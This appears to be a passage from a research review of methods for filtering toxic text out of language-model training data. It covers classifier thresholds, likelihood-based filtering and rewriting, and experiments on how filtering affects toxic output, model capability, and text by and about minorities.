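Developers can reduce these errors by having a more accurate model review the uncertain cases. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes software that does this for post-training data. Detoxify scores each example for six kinds of toxicity, and the software uses the highest score. In a sample configuration, it accepts examples that score below 0.1 and rejects those above 0.5. It can send the rest to a language model for review. The software's developers recommend raising the lower limit to 0.2 for medical, legal or social science text, which often discusses sensitive subjects without being toxic.

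The saving comes from running the language model only on unclear cases. But the language model never checks examples that Detoxify wrongly scores below 0.1, so it can't catch politely worded hate that Detoxify misses.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested two-stage filtering to remove hazardous knowledge rather than toxic language. A blocklist alone flagged 9.36% of the documents intended for the last phase of pre-training. A classifier then reviewed the flagged documents and cleared nearly half of them, which lowered the share removed to 4.96%. Here too, the classifier couldn't find documents that the blocklist had missed, because it reviewed only those already flagged.

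### Using a language model's own predictions

Most classifiers need thousands of labelled examples. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), Ngo, Raterink and colleagues at the AI company Cohere found a way to filter training data without them. They used the fact that a language model trained on unfiltered web text already has information about which statements tend to occur together. A racist sentence, for example, is much more likely to follow a page of racist propaganda than a recipe.

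They first trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 366 gigabytes of web text. They then wrote four trigger phrases, each a short statement of a view they wanted to remove from the collection. One of these was "Antifa is anti-American", and the others expressed hostility to immigrants, Black people and campaigners for social justice. (These phrases are tools for finding documents and have nothing to do with adversarial prompts.)

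For every document, the software took an excerpt from the beginning, added a trigger phrase to the end, and computed how likely the model found the phrase given the excerpt. If d is the excerpt and t is a phrase with tokens t₁ to t_K, then:

log p(t | d) = Σₖ log p(tₖ | d, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

The excerpt and phrase together could be no longer than 384 tokens, so an offensive passage further down a page had no effect on its score. The software calculated a score for each of the four phrases and removed the document if the highest was above −4.0. If the score were a total for the whole phrase, −4.0 would mean a probability of 1.8%, which is implausibly high for one particular sentence, so the scores are presumably averages per token.

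Ngo and colleagues applied a word blocklist and then this cut-off, and the resulting collection was 3.7% smaller than the original. Perspective did not flag most of the documents that the new method removed. The two methods therefore find largely different text, as one would expect, since the new method uses phrases about politics and race and Perspective is a classifier trained on rude comments.

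Eleven Cohere employees checked the ranking by labelling a sample of documents:

| Human label | Documents proposed for removal | Documents proposed for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.43% | 0.66% |
| Neutral discussion or criticism of harmful views | 5.86% | 0.80% |
| Not harmful | 83.16% | 92.66% |
| Unreadable or not in English | 1.55% | 5.88% |

Harmful documents were 14 times as common among those proposed for removal as among the rest, so the method does detect harmful text. However, the employees judged 83% of the documents proposed for removal to be harmless. The figures appear to describe the tenth of the collection with the highest scores. If so, removing that tenth would eliminate about 61% of all harmful documents, along with roughly nine harmless documents for each harmful one.

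Text that criticises racism was also more common among the documents proposed for removal, because it uses much the same vocabulary as racist text. The pages that the paper lists as scoring above −4.0 for the phrase about Antifa include angry political posts, but also a list of links to a cartoonist's other work and a newspaper's rules for reader comments, which include a request to avoid hateful material.

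Ngo and colleagues tested whether the filtering reduced toxic generation by training models with 355 million parameters on different versions of the collection. They gave the models prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and used Perspective to score 5,000 outputs from each model. They also ran the models on LAMBADA, which measures how often a model correctly predicts the last word of a passage.

| Training data | Maximum toxicity | LAMBADA accuracy |
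|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.93 | 68.0% |
| Word blocklist only | 0.88 | 62.2% |
| Blocklist and all four trigger phrases | 0.78 | 67.5% |
| Blocklist only, then fine-tuning on the fully filtered text | 0.80 | 61.9% |

The trigger phrases lowered the score twice as much as the blocklist did. However, the "unfiltered" collection included C4, whose makers had already applied their own word blocklist, so the experiment may understate the effect of a blocklist on raw web text.

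Fine-tuning the blocklist model on the fully filtered collection worked almost as well as training a new model on it. A developer with an existing model might therefore get most of the benefit without repeating pre-training.

Small differences in the scores mean little, because the paper gives only one result for each version of the data and no measure of how much scores vary between training runs. Models trained on text filtered with only one of the four phrases scored between 0.75 and 0.84. Two of these did slightly better than the model trained on text filtered with all four, even though using all four removes at least as many documents. But every single-phrase model scored below the blocklist model's 0.88, so the improvement is unlikely to be pure chance.

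The LAMBADA results are harder to explain. The blocklist lowered accuracy by almost six percentage points, and removing more documents recovered nearly all of that loss. Ngo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that their method produces a better collection than a blocklist alone. But the fully filtered collection had been through the same blocklist, so both collections lacked any useful text the blocklist removed.

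The method also has practical limits. Models with 128 million and 355 million parameters did not reliably find text related to the phrases, so a developer has to train a fairly large model on unfiltered text before filtering can begin. Phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia, possibly because the collection contained so much news. A model can't be expected to recognise hateful ideas that appeared after its training text was collected. Anyone can write the phrases, and Ngo and colleagues warn that a government or other group could use the method to remove its opponents' views from training data.

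### Rewriting instead of deleting

Deleting a document also removes whatever is useful in it. To avoid this, developers can remove only the toxic tokens or replace them with inoffensive wording. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a rewriting method that uses two language models.

Researchers fine-tuned a language model with 500 million parameters on hate speech, so that it gave hateful wording a high probability. They instructed a larger model, with 3 billion parameters, to rewrite each hateful passage without changing its meaning. An instruction alone often leaves some of the abuse in place, so the software also compared the two models' probabilities before choosing each token. It lowered the scores of tokens to which the smaller model gave a much higher probability than the larger one did, because those tokens were probably toxic.

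The strength of this intervention depended on how much the two models disagreed. If δ is the difference between their probability distributions, the software computed:

α = ln(1 + δ) / [1 + ln(1 + δ)]

This value is 0 when the models agree and approaches 1 as they diverge. A higher α made the software penalise more tokens and lower their scores further. Tokens it did not select kept their original scores, which was meant to preserve the rest of the meaning.

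The larger model wrote several versions of each passage with different amounts of randomness. The software kept the version that best combined low toxicity, as scored by Detoxify, with similarity to the original. The model generates the whole passage again, although Shao and colleagues describe this as locating and rewriting toxic spans.

The researchers tested the rewritten text by fine-tuning four existing models on it. They did not train any model from scratch, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a developer rewrote toxic documents before pre-training. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups. The researchers sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and scored them with Detoxify, so the results are not comparable with those from Perspective and RealToxicityPrompts.

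| Model | Toxicity probability before | Toxicity probability after | Variety of three-word sequences, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.44 / 0.21 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.45 / 0.26 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.46 / 0.21 |

The paper's abstract reports a fall from 0.42 to 0.18 for GPT2-XL, but 0.42 is the score of the best competing methods. The untreated model scored 0.54. On prompts about disability, which the researchers had left out of the rewritten dataset, GPT2-XL's toxicity probability fell from 0.40 to 0.19. The effect therefore extended to a kind of abuse missing from the fine-tuning data, though it may not extend to text from very different sources.

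Most of the improvement came from intervening in the choice of tokens. When the larger model rewrote the passages from an instruction alone, GPT2-XL's toxicity probability fell only to 0.48. With the intervention, it fell to 0.26 even with only one version of each passage.

The treated models also wrote less varied text, as the last column shows. This may explain part of the drop in toxicity, because 25 similar continuations offer fewer separate chances of a toxic one. The text was also less fluent. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts it, rose from 17.5 to 21.5 for GPT2-XL and from 7.5 to 18.4 for Llama 2. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by one to about four percentage points.

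Two gaps in the experiment make it hard to tell whether the rewriting itself was responsible for the result. Shao and colleagues did not compare it with deleting the hateful passages and fine-tuning on the rest, or with fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary clean text. They also used Detoxify both to select the rewritten passages and to grade the finished models, which has the same weakness as using Perspective for both filtering and grading.

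### What developers report

Published accounts of filtering in 2025 and 2026 differ widely in their methods and in how much they disclose. The *Olmo 3* report describes a web address filter that used the banned-word lists from FineWeb and an earlier collection, RefinedWeb, and removed roughly 1% of the web documents. Together with rules about length, repetition and language, it reduced the pool by about 85%, so filtering offensive addresses accounted for only a small part of the reduction.

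The Swiss developers of the Apertus models filtered their training data with open toxicity classifiers. According to *Apertus* (2025), they scored documents in nine languages and removed the top-scoring 5% in each. The training text covers 1,811 languages, so almost all of them had no filter of this kind. The developers have published the code for their data pipeline, so others can check and repeat the filtering.

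A filter that removes a fixed percentage of documents is easy to apply across languages, even though the same toxicity score may mean different things in each. But it removes the same share of a clean collection as of a very toxic one. If 2.1% of documents in a language are toxic, a filter that removes 5% discards 29 harmless documents for every 21 toxic ones, even with a perfect classifier.

The developers of LilMoo, a small Hindi model, rated each document for toxicity and excluded those rated 4 or higher. This removed 498,892 of 83.6 million documents, or 0.6%. According to *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), they kept the excluded documents as a separate dataset for research on toxicity. Others can therefore see what the filter removed, including its mistakes.

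Filters for general quality remove far more text than any of these. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model from the American company Reflection. After removing duplicates, Reflection used quality rules and classifiers to cut its English web text from 47 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion. Such filters might remove some abuse along with badly written pages, but FineWeb still contained harmful pages after quality filtering.

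The Beam report contains very little about offensive text itself. Reflection states that automated filters removed content that is "not safe for work", an informal label that usually refers to sexual or graphic material. It does not identify the classifier or give the threshold, the error rates or the amount of text removed, and it leaves filters for individual harms to future models. The report does give error rates for the program that finds blank pages in scanned documents, which had a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 96.5%.

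## How much does filtering the pre-training data reduce toxic output?

The most direct way to measure the effect of data filtering is to pre-train several models of the same design from scratch and change only the filter. Few researchers have done this because each filtering threshold needs its own pre-training run. Welbl and colleagues, for example, needed about five days on 128 cores of Google's AI processors for each model. In the two most detailed experiments, which used models with about 1.5 billion parameters, filtering made toxic output much less common but did not eliminate it.

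### Three thresholds on C4

Welbl and colleagues scored the documents in C4 with Perspective and trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters each. They trained one on all of C4 and the other three on versions that excluded documents scoring above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. Each model trained for 300,000 steps. The table gives each model's toxicity probability, which is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic.

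| Filter threshold | Documents kept | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

These filters are very strict. Only 0.6% of C4 scored 0.5 or more, so even the 0.2 threshold discarded about 24 documents that scored below 0.5 for every one that scored 0.5 or more. C4 had already been filtered with a word blocklist, so the experiment measures what a classifier adds to a blocklist. Filtering raw web text might have a larger effect.

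Toxicity probability fell by about half on toxic prompts and by three-fifths on non-toxic ones. However, if all prompts within each group are equally likely to produce toxic text, the chance that a single continuation is toxic fell by nearly a factor of four on toxic prompts, from 7.8% to 2.1%, and by about a factor of three on non-toxic prompts.

Without a prompt, the model with the 0.1 threshold did slightly worse than the one with the 0.2 threshold. The paper gives results for only one model per threshold, so this may be ordinary variation between training runs.

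Human ratings of toxicity also fell. When the prompts were tweets in African-American English, raters gave continuations an average toxicity of 0.11 for the unfiltered model and 0.02 for the most strictly filtered one. When the prompts were tweets in English closer to that of white Americans, the average fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Each figure comes from only 100 continuations and has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.04, so the ratings are stronger evidence that toxicity fell than of how much it fell.

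An output filter reduced toxicity more than any of the data filters. Welbl and colleagues generated up to four continuations from the untreated model for each one they needed, and kept the first that a separate classifier scored as very unlikely to be toxic. If none passed, they kept the one with the lowest score. This gave toxicity probabilities of 0.05 on non-toxic prompts and 0.31 on toxic ones. Adding the output filter to the model trained on the most strictly filtered data lowered them to 0.01 and 0.08, so data filtering still helped when the output was also filtered.

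### More thresholds and a second collection

The widest set of comparisons comes from Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pre-trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and the Pile, which combines web pages with books, academic papers, computer code and other sources. Their copy of C4 had not been filtered with the word blocklist, so they could test the blocklist separately. They trained every model for the same number of steps, or about 185 billion tokens.

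The next table shows toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts for the filters that remove toxic documents.

| Filter | C4 kept | C4: non-toxic / toxic prompts | Pile kept | Pile: non-toxic / toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.42 / 0.85 | 100% | 0.44 / 0.89 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | 0.42 / 0.84 | 99% | 0.44 / 0.86 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | 0.40 / 0.81 | 97% | 0.42 / 0.80 |
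| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | 0.35 / 0.71 | 91% | 0.40 / 0.83 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | 0.30 / 0.65 | 81% | 0.35 / 0.83 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | 0.20 / 0.55 | 60% | 0.31 / 0.79 |
| Word blocklist | 79% | 0.32 / 0.75 | 71% | 0.34 / 0.76 |

Longpre and colleagues also used prompts that mention a gender, race or religion, and measured what share of all continuations were toxic. With the strictest filter, that share fell from 3.9% to 1.2% on C4 and from 4.6% to 2.2% on the Pile.

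The blocklist clearly reduced toxicity, but the classifier achieved a similar overall reduction while removing less data. On C4, a threshold of 0.7 lowered toxicity about as much as the blocklist while removing 14% of the data instead of 21%. On the Pile, a threshold of 0.5 came close to the blocklist's overall result and kept ten percentage points more of the data, but no classifier threshold did as well as the blocklist on toxic prompts.

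Filtering generally had a weaker effect on the Pile. Removing 40% of the data lowered toxicity probability on toxic prompts by 0.10, compared with 0.30 for a similar cut to C4. The Pile scores also moved up and down between thresholds. One possible reason is that the Pile's documents are on average 2.4 times as long as C4's. A single score for a whole book can miss an abusive chapter, especially if Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, as Hartmann and colleagues report.

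A threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of Longpre and colleagues' copy of C4, but Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6% of their older copy scored that high. The blocklist explains part of the gap, since it would have removed 21% of the newer copy. But even if all of those documents had scored above 0.5, about 3.6% of the remaining documents would have too, six times the share in the older copy. The rest of the gap probably comes from changes to Perspective or from different ways of scoring long documents.

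It is therefore safer to compare filters by how much of the data they left. With 57% of C4 left, Welbl and colleagues measured 0.20 on non-toxic prompts and 0.56 on toxic ones. With 61% left, Longpre and colleagues measured 0.20 and 0.55. This close match must be partly luck, since the teams started from different copies of C4 and sampled text differently. With about 85% left, the results were further apart, at 0.28 and 0.63 for Welbl and colleagues and 0.35 and 0.71 for Longpre and colleagues.

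### How much text a filter has to remove

In both experiments, stricter filtering generally led to less toxic output. This dose-response pattern is good evidence that toxic documents in the training data cause some of the toxic output, though the relationship is not simple.

Removing only the documents that Perspective scored as most toxic had little effect on toxic output. When Longpre and colleagues removed the 2% of C4 that scored above 0.95, none of their three measures changed by more than half a percentage point. Removing 5% lowered toxicity probability by 0.02 on non-toxic prompts and 0.04 on toxic ones. Perspective's scores don't measure severity, so the many documents with middling scores may together contain more toxic passages than the few with the highest scores.

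The filters for offensive text reported for LilMoo, Olmo 3 and Apertus removed 5% of documents or less. These filters use different methods, so the results for Perspective don't transfer directly. But if they work similarly, removing so few documents would make only a small difference to how often a base model writes something toxic.

Stricter filtering can bring diminishing returns. In Welbl and colleagues' experiment, removing the first 15% of C4 lowered toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts by 0.16. Removing another 28% lowered it by 0.08, and a further 35% by 0.03. Part of this flattening may come from the classifier that graded the outputs wrongly marking some as toxic. The Pile results flattened too. On toxic prompts, however, Welbl and colleagues' last filtering step lowered toxicity probability by twice as much as the step before it.

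Longpre and colleagues' C4 models show no such flattening. As the share of data removed rose from 5% to 39%, each additional ten percentage points lowered toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts by 0.05 to 0.07. Longpre and colleagues did not test stricter filters, so it is unclear where the returns would start to diminish. A developer therefore can't assume that a moderate filter gets most of the benefit.

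### Toxic documents or a smaller dataset?

A stricter filter leaves less training text. If the amount of training stays the same, the model trains on more repeated and less varied text, and either change might affect how often its output is toxic. The experiments above varied the toxicity and size of the dataset together, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

Repeated training data was probably not a serious problem for Welbl and colleagues. Every model trained for 300,000 steps on 256 text sequences per step, or 76.8 million sequences in total, and the smallest collection had 78 million documents. If a sequence held roughly one document, even the model trained on the most strictly filtered data went through its collection only about once. They also saw no sign of overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely to do well on new text.

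Better evidence comes from Longpre and colleagues, who also removed text for reasons other than toxicity. They trained one model without the 8% of C4 that Perspective scored as *least* toxic. Its toxicity probability rose from 0.42 to 0.50 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.85 to 0.88 on toxic ones. Removing all the code and mathematics from the Pile, 19% of the collection, made almost no difference. A smaller dataset does not by itself make a model less toxic, so the reductions from toxicity filtering must depend largely on which documents the filter removes.

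Strict filtering also makes a model worse at predicting text in general, but results for untreated models don't suggest that this alone would make its output less toxic. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had almost identical toxicity scores, although GPT-3 is far larger.

Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping the size of the dataset constant. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) replaced every example that scored above 0.25 on Detoxify with clean text. But it also used Detoxify to evaluate the finished models, so its results would not count any toxic output that Detoxify misses.

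### Why filtering for quality can raise toxicity

Most developers also filter out low-quality text such as spam. Longpre and colleagues found that this increased the proportion of abusive text in the remaining data. They used a classifier that Google had used to filter the training data for GLaM and PaLM. The classifier scores web pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They trained four models on C4 with progressively stricter filters, which kept between 91% and 46% of the data.

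All four filtered models were more toxic than the unfiltered one. On non-toxic prompts, toxicity probability rose from 0.42 to between 0.44 and 0.46. Averaged over three measures, toxic generation rose by 7% to 11%.

The size of this increase is doubtful, because the paper gives two sets of results for a model trained on unfiltered C4. On prompts about gender, race and religion, 3.4% of the model's continuations were toxic in the comparison of quality filters, but 3.9% were toxic in the comparison of toxicity filters. With the second set as the baseline, the average increase shrinks to between 3% and 6%. The rise on non-toxic prompts is more convincing, since the baseline was 0.42 in both comparisons and all four models exceeded it.

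One explanation is that quality filters mostly discard bland text, such as advertisements and lists. Suppose that 2% of the documents in a collection are toxic, and that a quality filter removes half of all documents but only a quarter of the toxic ones. Then 3% of the remaining documents are toxic. Longpre and colleagues found some support for this explanation, since documents with high toxicity scores had higher average quality scores than those with low toxicity scores. Books were the clearest case, because they were well edited but also contained a lot of swearing, insults and sex.

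Other results fit this account of books. Longpre and colleagues found that overall toxic generation fell by 6% when they removed books, which make up only 7% of the Pile, and rose by 4% when they instead removed Wikipedia, which makes up 2%. Differences this small could be chance. GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on books, had the highest toxicity scores of the five untreated models that Gehman and colleagues tested.

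The loss of bland, low-quality text doesn't fully explain why quality filters raised toxicity. If it did, removing high-quality text should have lowered toxicity. But when Longpre and colleagues trained a model without the *highest*-quality 27% of C4, its toxicity rose by about as much as that of the models with ordinary quality filters. They also found little difference in toxicity between documents with high and low quality scores.

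The increase in toxicity also can't come only from better models following the tone of a prompt more closely. The ordinary quality filters improved the models' average results on question-answering tests, while removing the best text worsened those results, yet toxicity rose in both cases. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score can't account for the pattern. A quality filter is therefore no substitute for a toxicity filter, even if it removes most of the collection.

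### Does learning from Wikipedia solve the problem?

If filtering works by making the training text cleaner, the limiting case would be a model trained only on text as polite as an encyclopaedia's. Gehman and colleagues appear to have tested such a model, CTRL-Wiki, which they describe as "trained on just Wikipedia". They were surprised that its toxicity probability was still 0.44 on non-toxic prompts and 0.82 on toxic ones.

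CTRL-Wiki was not a Wikipedia-only model, however. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, describe a single model with 1.63 billion parameters that learned from 140 gigabytes of text. This included Wikipedia in four languages, but also OpenWebText, posts from 45 Reddit forums, news, books and Amazon reviews. During training, each sequence began with a control code that identified its source. For a text x with code c, the model learned:

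p(x | c) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c)

CTRL uses the same parameters for every control code. "CTRL-Wiki" is the full model run with the Wikipedia code, as Gehman and colleagues' description of their models also makes clear. *BOLD* (2021), a later test of bias in generated text, uses the name in the same way.

The result therefore shows the effect of asking a model for a clean style rather than of training it only on clean text. With the code alone, CTRL-Wiki produced markedly less toxic text than the other models. When a prompt followed the code, CTRL-Wiki did only slightly better than the same model with the code for web text, which scored 0.50 and 0.85. This is unsurprising, because a dozen words of angry web text are strong evidence that the passage does not come from Wikipedia, and the model had learned how such passages usually continue.

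*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found a similar effect when models generated text with no prompt other than Wikipedia's web address. Researchers scored 4,096 generated passages with Detoxify. Adding the address lowered average toxicity, and it worked better in models that had seen web addresses alongside their training documents. The experiment did not test whether the effect would survive a hostile prompt.

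Welbl and colleagues' most strictly filtered model scored 0.17 and 0.41 on the two kinds of prompt, lower than CTRL-Wiki on both. Removing toxic text from the training data therefore seems to reduce toxic output much more than asking for a polite style afterwards. None of these researchers trained a model on Wikipedia alone, so it remains unknown how far filtering could lower the scores.

### Larger and more recent models

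No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of toxicity filtering in a model with more than 2 billion parameters. *Deep Ignorance* identifies two recent open studies of filtering harmful and toxic text, one of them *Safety Pretraining*, and both used models below that size. *Deep Ignorance* also tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, but it removed hazardous knowledge rather than toxic language. Facts that appear in a few specialised documents may be easier to keep out of a model than toxic language, which occurs all over the web.

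Cost is one obstacle to measuring the effect of filtering. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) tested whether a model could learn to recognise toxic text without learning to write it. The researchers could not afford to train a model from scratch, so they continued training a partly trained one with a billion parameters for about 4 billion tokens. That model had already learned from a collection filtered for toxicity, so the results can't show what the original filtering achieved.

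Commercial developers have the computing power to compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, but they have not published such a comparison. According to *Deep Ignorance*, several leading companies say that they filter harmful text before pre-training, but none explains exactly what it removed or how it judged the result. The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* has the same gap. Reflection filtered Beam's pre-training data, but it also trained a separate safety model and transferred that model's behaviour to the final one. Even if Beam rarely writes anything toxic, outsiders can't tell how much of that is due to the filtering.

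GPT-2 and GPT-3 have similar toxicity scores, which suggests that the effect of filtering might not depend much on model size either. But larger models tend to remember more from rare examples, so filtering might help them less if they learn more from the toxic documents it misses. A useful first test would be to compare two models with tens of billions of parameters, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data.

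## What does filtering cost?

A filter strict enough to change a model's output noticeably also removes a great deal of ordinary text. Models trained on the remaining text have been somewhat worse at predicting text, answering questions and recognising abuse. Their predictions have worsened most on text by and about minorities.

### General ability

Welbl and colleagues measured their models' loss on Wikipedia articles and on C4 documents reserved for testing, grouped by Perspective score. For comparison, they trained a smaller model with 417 million parameters on unfiltered C4.

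| Model | Clean documents (below 0.1) | Toxic documents (0.5 or more) | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, no filter | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
| 417 million parameters, no filter | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 |

On C4 as a whole, the strictest filter raised the loss to roughly that of the smaller model, which has 70% fewer parameters.

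The loss rose most on toxic documents, but this is largely the purpose of the filter, since a model that predicts insults poorly is less likely to write them. Toxic documents also make up so little of C4 that they add only about 0.005 to the average loss. The main drawback is that the strictest filter also raised the loss on clean documents by 0.17, so the model gave the correct token in them about 16% less probability on average.

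The two milder filters raised the loss on clean documents by only 0.02 or 0.03, even though one of them, with a threshold of 0.1, removed 43% of the collection. The strictest filter also removed documents that scored between 0.05 and 0.1, which make up about 35% of C4 and are counted as clean in the table. Part of the increase in loss under the strictest filter therefore comes from testing the model on a kind of document it never saw in training.

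The strictest filter also lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, from 50.1% to 34.9%. LAMBADA takes its passages from novels, and fiction contains a lot of swearing and violence, so the filter may have removed much of the web text that most resembled the test. Human raters, however, found the treated models' continuations about as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt as the untreated model's, with gaps of no more than 4%.

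Longpre and colleagues tested a more practical skill, question answering, by fine-tuning their models for it and testing them on about 30 question sets. The table shows how the average score changed relative to the model trained on all of C4.

| Documents removed from C4 | Share of C4 kept | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
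| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |
| Low quality, mildest filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Low quality, strictest filter | 46% | +0.7% |
| The highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |

The strictest toxicity filter reduced performance most on questions about web pages (−4.4%) and Wikipedia articles (−3.8%), and barely reduced it on academic questions (−0.3%). With only one model per filter, differences of about 1% could be due to chance, but the steady decline from one threshold to the next is less likely to be.

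### Less data or different data?

A model trained on less text may do worse regardless of what was removed, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this might explain their result. Training a model on a random sample of C4 the same size as the filtered version would test this directly.

The strictest quality filter removed 54% of C4, more than any of the toxicity filters, and the average score still rose slightly. Removing the least toxic 8% also raised it. The amount of text removed therefore can't fully explain why toxicity filtering lowers scores. A random cut might still lower them, however, because a quality filter mostly discards text that a model would learn little from.

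Repetition is also an unlikely cause. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports 198 billion tokens in C4 without its word blocklist. If 61% of those remained after filtering, training on 185 billion tokens would take about one and a half passes through the filtered collection, or somewhat more once duplicates are removed. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites earlier research in which the returns from repeated text diminished only after about four passes.

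A better explanation is that some of the most useful text is also offensive. When Longpre and colleagues removed the books from the Pile, just 7% of the collection, question-answering scores fell by 2.7%, as much as they did after the strictest toxicity filter on C4. Removing code and mathematics, 19% of the collection, lowered them by only 0.1%. The Pile's books contain swearing and sex, but they also cover a wide range of subjects, and a toxicity filter can't remove the offensive text without losing some of that range.

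### Recognising toxic text

The same trade-off appears when a model has to identify abuse. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their models to label offensive posts, machine-written statements about minorities, and hateful messages that people had written to fool classifiers. Models pre-trained on more strictly filtered text did worse. The model pre-trained without the *least* toxic documents did best on every test set, but it also wrote toxic text more often than the unfiltered model.

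Removing whole sources from the Pile had a similar effect. The average score for identifying toxicity fell by 1.9% without the Common Crawl text, 1.5% without OpenWebText, and 1.3% without books. Each removal also reduced toxic generation.

Welbl and colleagues tested recognition differently. They trained a simple classifier to detect toxic text from a language model's internal activations, so its accuracy depended on how clearly the model distinguished toxic text from other text. They measured this with the F₁ score, which combines precision P and recall R:

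F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

The score was 0.78 for the unfiltered model and 0.73 for the most strictly filtered one. If precision and recall were equal, the first classifier would miss 22 of every 100 toxic texts and the second would miss 27. On a platform that receives a million toxic comments, the second would miss 50,000 more.

Moderation tools such as Llama Guard are themselves adapted language models, so a developer who filters strictly to make a chatbot more polite may end up with a worse base model for moderating users' comments or checking the chatbot's answers. Methods in which a model judges its own output could suffer too. Longpre and colleagues therefore advise developers to prioritise recognising toxicity during pre-training and to reduce toxic generation by other means afterwards.

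Their results suggest that this drawback is small, at least after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The model trained on the Pile without any Common Crawl text scored between 82 and 90 on the four test sets, compared with 84 to 91 for the model trained on the full Pile. A company could also build its moderation tool from a separate model trained on unfiltered text. This is cheap if a suitable open model exists, but very expensive if the company has to pre-train a second model.

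### Text by and about minorities

Average scores can hide a large drop in performance on text about a small group. Welbl and colleagues compared their models' loss on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and about Americans of different ethnic backgrounds. The unfiltered model predicted the sentences about men and women almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering raised both losses, but more for women. It also raised the loss more for minority ethnic groups than for European Americans. The increase was largest for Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted text about them best.

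The pattern was similar for dialect. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on tweets in African-American English (5.53) than on tweets in English closer to that of white Americans (4.77), and filtering widened the gap. Human raters found the filtered model's continuations of such tweets less toxic, so filtering can reduce abuse in response to a group's language while making the model worse at predicting that language.

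Loss can also understate this kind of harm. Suppose that a program checks a model's output and rejects some texts at random, with a probability that depends on their content, but accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. If p(x) is the original probability of text x, a(x) is the chance of accepting it, and Z is the share of all output accepted, then the new probability is:

q(x) = p(x)a(x) / Z ≥ εp(x)

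The inequality holds because Z can't exceed 1. For a text of n tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most −(ln ε)/n. If the program rejected 99% of 100-token texts about women, the loss per token on them would rise by no more than 0.046, even though the service would hardly ever mention women. This proof applies to output filters, but Welbl and colleagues warn of a similar problem with data filtering. A small difference in loss between groups doesn't rule out bias, though a large one is evidence of it.

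### Whose text the C4 blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues examined the text that C4's word blocklist removed by comparing C4 with a version that had gone through every other filter. They estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and census data on race and ethnicity.

| Estimated variety of English | Documents removed by the blocklist |
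|---|---|
| African-American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Only 0.07% of the documents in the finished collection were in African-American English. If the blocklist removed 42% of such documents, they made up only about 0.11% of the collection before it was applied. Most of the shortage therefore comes from the contents of the crawl, the earlier filters, or the difficulty of recognising the dialect on web pages with a tool designed for tweets. That tool may also exaggerate the difference in removal rates if it treats some of the blocklisted words as signs of African-American English.

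The blocklist removed 8% of documents but 21% of tokens, so the removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those it kept. This is a predictable flaw in a rule that discards a page for a single blocked word, because longer pages are more likely to contain one.

In a sample of 100,000 documents removed by the blocklist, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual in content. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. Words for sexual orientations were more strongly associated with removal than words for races or ethnic groups. In a small sample of removed documents that mentioned lesbian or gay people, Dodge and colleagues found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of this smaller sample was material the blocklist was meant to catch, but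 they still recommend against using blocklists on web text.

### How identity words become signs of abuse

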